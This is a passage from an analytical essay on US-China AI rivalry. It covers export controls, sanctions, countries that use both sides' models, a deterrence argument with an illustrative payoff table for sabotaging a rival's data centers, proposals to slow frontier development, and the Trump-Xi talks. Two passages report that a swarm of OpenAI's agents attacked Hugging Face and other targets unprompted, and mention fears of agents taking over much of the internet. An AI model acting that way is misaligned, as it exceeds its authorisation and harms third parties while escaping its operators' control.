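Current spending does not show whether either government would rescue a failing developer. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025. He said the United States had at least five major frontier companies and "if one fails, others will take its place". That policy is sensible for a country with five developers, but it does not indicate what Washington would do if the last one were failing. The government's treatment of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, is better evidence. It took a stake of about 10% in August 2025 because no other American company could easily replace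 Intel's factories.

Past shocks have made both governments more willing to spend. Liu and Widder found that neither government gave up on building at a huge scale after DeepSeek's R1 seemed to show that good models could be cheap. US officials concluded that the country needed more energy and faster construction. If each government reacts to the other's successes in this way, developers in a country that falls behind are likely to get more public money.

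### Measures that could remove a rival

Anthropic wants the government to punish the distillation that US security agencies alleged in September 2026. The effect would depend on the penalty. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a license before selling it controlled technology. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for other reasons, and Zhipu still reached the global top three on a major benchmark in June 2026. Listing evidently does not displace a developer by itself.

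Full financial sanctions would be much harsher, because they would bar American companies from paying or doing business with the developer, and foreign banks would probably avoid it too. Moonshot would lose its American API customers and foreign investors within weeks. Such sanctions are the closest Washington can come to shutting down a company that depends on exports, but they would do less damage to one that sells mainly in China.

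China's own measure restricts what its companies may send abroad. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) gives the main terms:

- The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it through a website, app or API.
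- Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt.
- New open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

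As drafted, the controls protect Chinese developers' secrets without stopping their main foreign sales. They could seriously harm those developers only if Beijing began refusing licenses for open weights, which would mainly benefit the American companies that Chinese open models now undercut. Beijing would presumably refuse a license only if it thought a model was too dangerous or too valuable to give away.

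China's control of gallium and rare earths gives it a more direct way to hurt American developers. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House's account of the September 2026 summit mentions continuing American concerns about shortages. The United States has comparable power over chips. Either government can badly hurt the other's developers, and each knows it would suffer for doing so.

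### Countries that use both

Each government also wants other countries to use its companies' AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a program to export American chips, models and software as a single package. China offers cheap open models and help with using them under its "AI for all" initiative. If most countries adopted one side's AI and excluded the other's, the excluded developers would be left with their home market and a few allied countries.

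Some governments have made such choices, mostly about hardware or about their own offices:

| Country | Limits on Chinese AI | Use of Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | The AI company G42 removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 | A university in Abu Dhabi and G42 built the K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025 |
| Singapore | | The national AI program based a version of its regional language model on Qwen in 2025, after using Meta's Llama |
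| Malaysia | Officials withdrew an announcement about a Huawei-powered national AI system a day after making it in 2025 | The announcement had also included DeepSeek |
| Australia | The government banned DeepSeek from its devices in February 2025 | Private users can still use it |
| South Korea | Regulators suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025 | The app returned in April after privacy changes |

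The Emirates' combination of American chips and a Chinese model is probably the most telling example. American pressure worked on hardware, which a supplier can withhold, but not on open weights, which G42 could download without permission. These examples are few and I didn't choose them at random, so we can't infer from them what most countries will do.

Usage figures show more division. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but very little in North America and most of Europe. DeepSeek does best where American companies don't offer their services or where people can't afford them. This looks somewhat like the way alliances and trade divide Airbus and Boeing customers, with a large group of countries buying from both.

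A country can use both American and Chinese technology while paying only American companies. When a foreign university builds on Qwen, Alibaba earns nothing directly, while Nvidia earns a great deal from the chips. A country that keeps a Chinese model in case it loses access to American ones helps Chinese developers politically, because it will resist a worldwide ban on Chinese models. It helps pay for those developers' next model only if it also buys their services.

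### The threat of sabotage

All these rules depend on neither government being desperate. If one country were about to build superintelligence, the other might attack the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat already keeps either country from winning outright. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and has invested in AI and defense companies, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI before joining Meta.

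They argue that the United States and China each have a reason to stop the other from building superintelligence. If the United States built it first and controlled it, China would be at its mercy. If the United States lost control of it, China would suffer along with everyone else. The same is true with the countries reversed. AI projects are also easy to attack because they need huge data centers, with power lines and cooling systems that nobody can hide. Each government knows this, so neither should dare to make an all-out bid for dominance.

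"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which countries would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation. An attacker could start with spying and quiet tampering, move to open cyberattacks on power plants, and bomb data centers as a last resort. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals inspect them.

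This example uses made-up numbers to show when each kind of attack makes sense. Suppose China's leaders rate the harm of American dominance at 100 and the chance that a project leads to it at q. On the same scale, tampering has a downside of 1 for them and removes 10% of the danger, a cyberattack has a downside of 10 and removes 30%, and a missile strike has a downside of 40, because of likely retaliation, and removes 80%. The net value is then 10q − 1 for tampering, 30q − 10 for a cyberattack, and 80q − 40 for a missile strike.

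| Chance of American dominance (q) | Best choice for China |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Do nothing |
| 10% to 45% | Tamper quietly |
| 45% to 60% | Launch an open cyberattack |
| Above 60% | Bomb the data centers |

If American companies could rebuild, so that bombing removed only half the danger, bombing would never be China's best choice. The threat of war therefore deters an American project only if an attack would do lasting damage and Chinese leaders were fairly sure of the danger. They could justify covert sabotage with much less certainty.

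The nuclear analogy has an important flaw. Nuclear deterrence threatens a country that uses its weapons, which everyone would notice. The AI version threatens a country for trying to build something, which makes it closer to a preventive strike. Preventive strikes have a mixed record. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, but China tested its first bomb without interference. None of these targets had nuclear weapons at the time, and both the United States and China have them now. Quiet sabotage is a better precedent for action against a nuclear power. The New York Times reported in 2017 that American hackers had tried to spoil North Korean missile tests.

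It may also be hard to tell when a rival has begun a bid for dominance. AI Frontiers, which expects a similar threat of attack, argued in April 2025 that spies could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work because it would need so much power and so many researchers. That was reasonable then but looks weaker now, because the companies that use AI to speed up their research do it in much the same data centers that serve their customers. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could estimate the speedup only within a wide range. A Chinese intelligence agency would know less, so China might attack too early or too late.

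Even if the standoff worked perfectly, it would only prevent one country from using a lead to dominate the other. China could avoid being dominated and still have no developer within a year of the frontier. Sabotage could also cause displacement if it crippled the data centers of the country that had fewer. The argument is a good reason to doubt that either government would do nothing while the other won, but it is little help in predicting which companies would survive.

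### Slowing down by no more than the lead

The alternative to threats is an agreement. In September 2026 Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing progress without stopping it so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

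His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of AI development, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Until there is a wider agreement, American developers would slow down by no more than their lead over China.

That limit leaves little room for delay. Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, but measurements from 2026 put the lead at between two and eight months. The simple model of research speed and copying gives a rough estimate of how much a slowdown would shrink that lead. If Chinese developers start about six months behind and American developers work at half speed for a year, the Americans lose six months of progress. The Chinese lag then falls to about two months if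 Chinese research is slow and copying is fast, and almost disappears if Chinese research is nearly as fast as American research.

Amodei wants to gain time by slowing China down. In the second part of his essay, in November, he called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills on chips and chipmaking that Amodei supports for this purpose. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has room for reasonable precautions but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

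It is hard to ask Beijing to cooperate while denying it chips, because China would be agreeing to a slower race in which it stayed behind. It might accept if it feared uncontrolled AI more than staying behind, or if the United States offered something in return.

Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He says that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is "nowhere near that long", so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

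Lifland also estimated how much time Amodei's more specific ideas would gain. One is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has promised to try 14.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
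| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from the group's own forecasting model, have wide ranges, and assume the rule covers every small improvement from January 2027. The longer waiting period would use up most of a three-month lead. If Lifland is right that safety takes years, any slowdown within Amodei's limit would be far too short.

Parrack argues that the United States can slow down more than its measured lead suggests, because its advantage in compute would make up for losing some of that lead. Rushing has also caused delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, disagrees and sides with Trump, who wants to win the race.

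Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's proposal for an agreed speed limit among American companies, which should make people ask what the companies gain from it. The limit would reduce their research costs and make it harder for any of them to overtake Anthropic. Amodei answers that governments should require the limits and have the power to block dangerous models, which would give companies less control over the rules.

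An agreement between the two countries would depend on trust. AI Frontiers calls this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, in which both countries would rather hold back together but will race if they expect the other to. Suppose a country scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. It should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. If a race is so dangerous that each country scores only 1 when both race, it needs to be just over half sure. This is why AI Frontiers thinks inspections don't have to be perfect. But a government that believes racing alone would give it a decisive advantage might score that outcome at 5, and would then race however much it trusted the other.

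The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies can't manage risks on this scale alone. It wants an international body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Such a body might reassure countries that use both American and Chinese models, though neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in giving it that authority.

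### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. At the White House in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. These details come from a White House fact sheet, and Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

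The channel could still be useful. If an American company's runaway agents attacked Chinese systems, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake the attack for deliberate sabotage. A quick call could prevent retaliation if the officials believed the explanation.

They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a promise that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That version leaves out the thousands of minor decisions that armed forces make for every major operation. Even so, it goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

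The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries the state news agency's report, in which Xi called for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but which doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

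The two leaders also want different things from the talks. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported in September that Xi was urging safeguards while Trump resisted limits on AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could control the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi risks little by calling for restraint while China is behind, because a slowdown would mostly restrain the United States. His words alone are therefore weak evidence of what China would accept, even if his concern is sincere.

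Trump and Xi have not agreed to any limits on what American or Chinese developers may build or sell. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the two leaders met in Shenzhen, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two countries' trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, and Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
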